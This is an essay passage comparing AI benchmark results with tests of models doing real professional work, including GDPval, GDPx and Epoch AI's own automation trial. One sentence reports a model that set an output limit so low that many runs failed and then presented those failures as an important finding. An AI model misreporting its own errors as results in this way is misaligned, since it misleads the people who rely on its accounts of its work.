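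A second test from October 2025, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), gave a very different impression of the same generation of models. Its tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own work. The best models were already approaching these experts in the quality of their output, and scores were rising roughly linearly over time.

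Within the same month, one team found models close to professionals and another found that the best agent could replace them on 2.5% of projects. The kind of work probably explains the difference. Many of the freelance projects require drawings, 3D models, video or sound, which language models produce much less reliably than documents. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more context about a task, and in ordinary work a person has to gather much of that context alone.

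Kan, Megalaa and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in November 2026 but did badly at software engineering. The choice of fields can therefore change which model looks best, and presumably how close that model seems to human performance.

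Epoch AI ran the most direct test of whether models can take over a job by giving them tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the results for 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Six models each got one attempt per task. Each had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would have. The researchers graded the results against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee's work.

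Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues call this a failure because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if it had come from an employee. The unmet requirements were also often the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

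The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. The Remote Labor Index had shown a similar pattern. According to a reader's comment on the article, 45.6% of the failures on that index involved work below professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed work.

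Two features of the study make the models look worse. First, the researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing a task that a model can do lowers its average. Second, the 100% mark is a requirement, not a measured human score, and a new employee might well miss some items on a first attempt. The sample is small, with 11 tasks from one organisation, and Epoch AI's staff both wrote the standard and judged the results.

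In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 with the phrase "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and four other models in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met its standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch AI's own index at the time. The two claims may both be true of different tasks, but the best benchmark scores did not yet mean that a model could do the work Epoch AI tested.

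Hong and colleagues argue that benchmark scores have risen faster than the economic effects of AI because partly correct work doesn't replace a worker. When work meets two thirds of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, so it saves only some time. Once a model does a task well enough not to need these corrections, people can hand over the whole task. On this view, practical effects may arrive suddenly even if the underlying abilities improve steadily.

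### What would count as evidence against each view

Few people in this debate have written down what would change their minds, but their arguments imply much of the answer. Those who believe in a general ability should expect performance on unfamiliar work to keep rising with the index. If the index rose for another year while scores on the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's work tests did not, the common factor would seem to reflect something about benchmarks rather than a general ability. It would be even harder for them to explain a model that beat people on every published test but did badly whenever someone wrote a new one.

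Chollet's 2024 condition for convincing sceptics is demanding, since it requires that nobody can still devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Hong and colleagues set a more practical condition, that a model's work meets the full standard for an employee. Models would have to do this on open-ended tasks as well as on charts and code, and at organisations that had no part in designing the test. If they did, a sceptic who still called their ability narrow would need to name ordinary work that they could not do.

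An experiment could provide evidence against either view. Researchers would collect tasks from many workplaces after several models had been released, then give them to employees and the models with the same instructions and information. Graders would not know who had done which work. Before seeing any results, the researchers would use the index to predict each model's score. Accurate predictions would be strong evidence that benchmarks measure an ability that carries over to work, and the employees' results would show how far the models' ability is from theirs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, warn that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so the study would need long and varied tasks to keep models from reaching near-maximum scores before it was finished.
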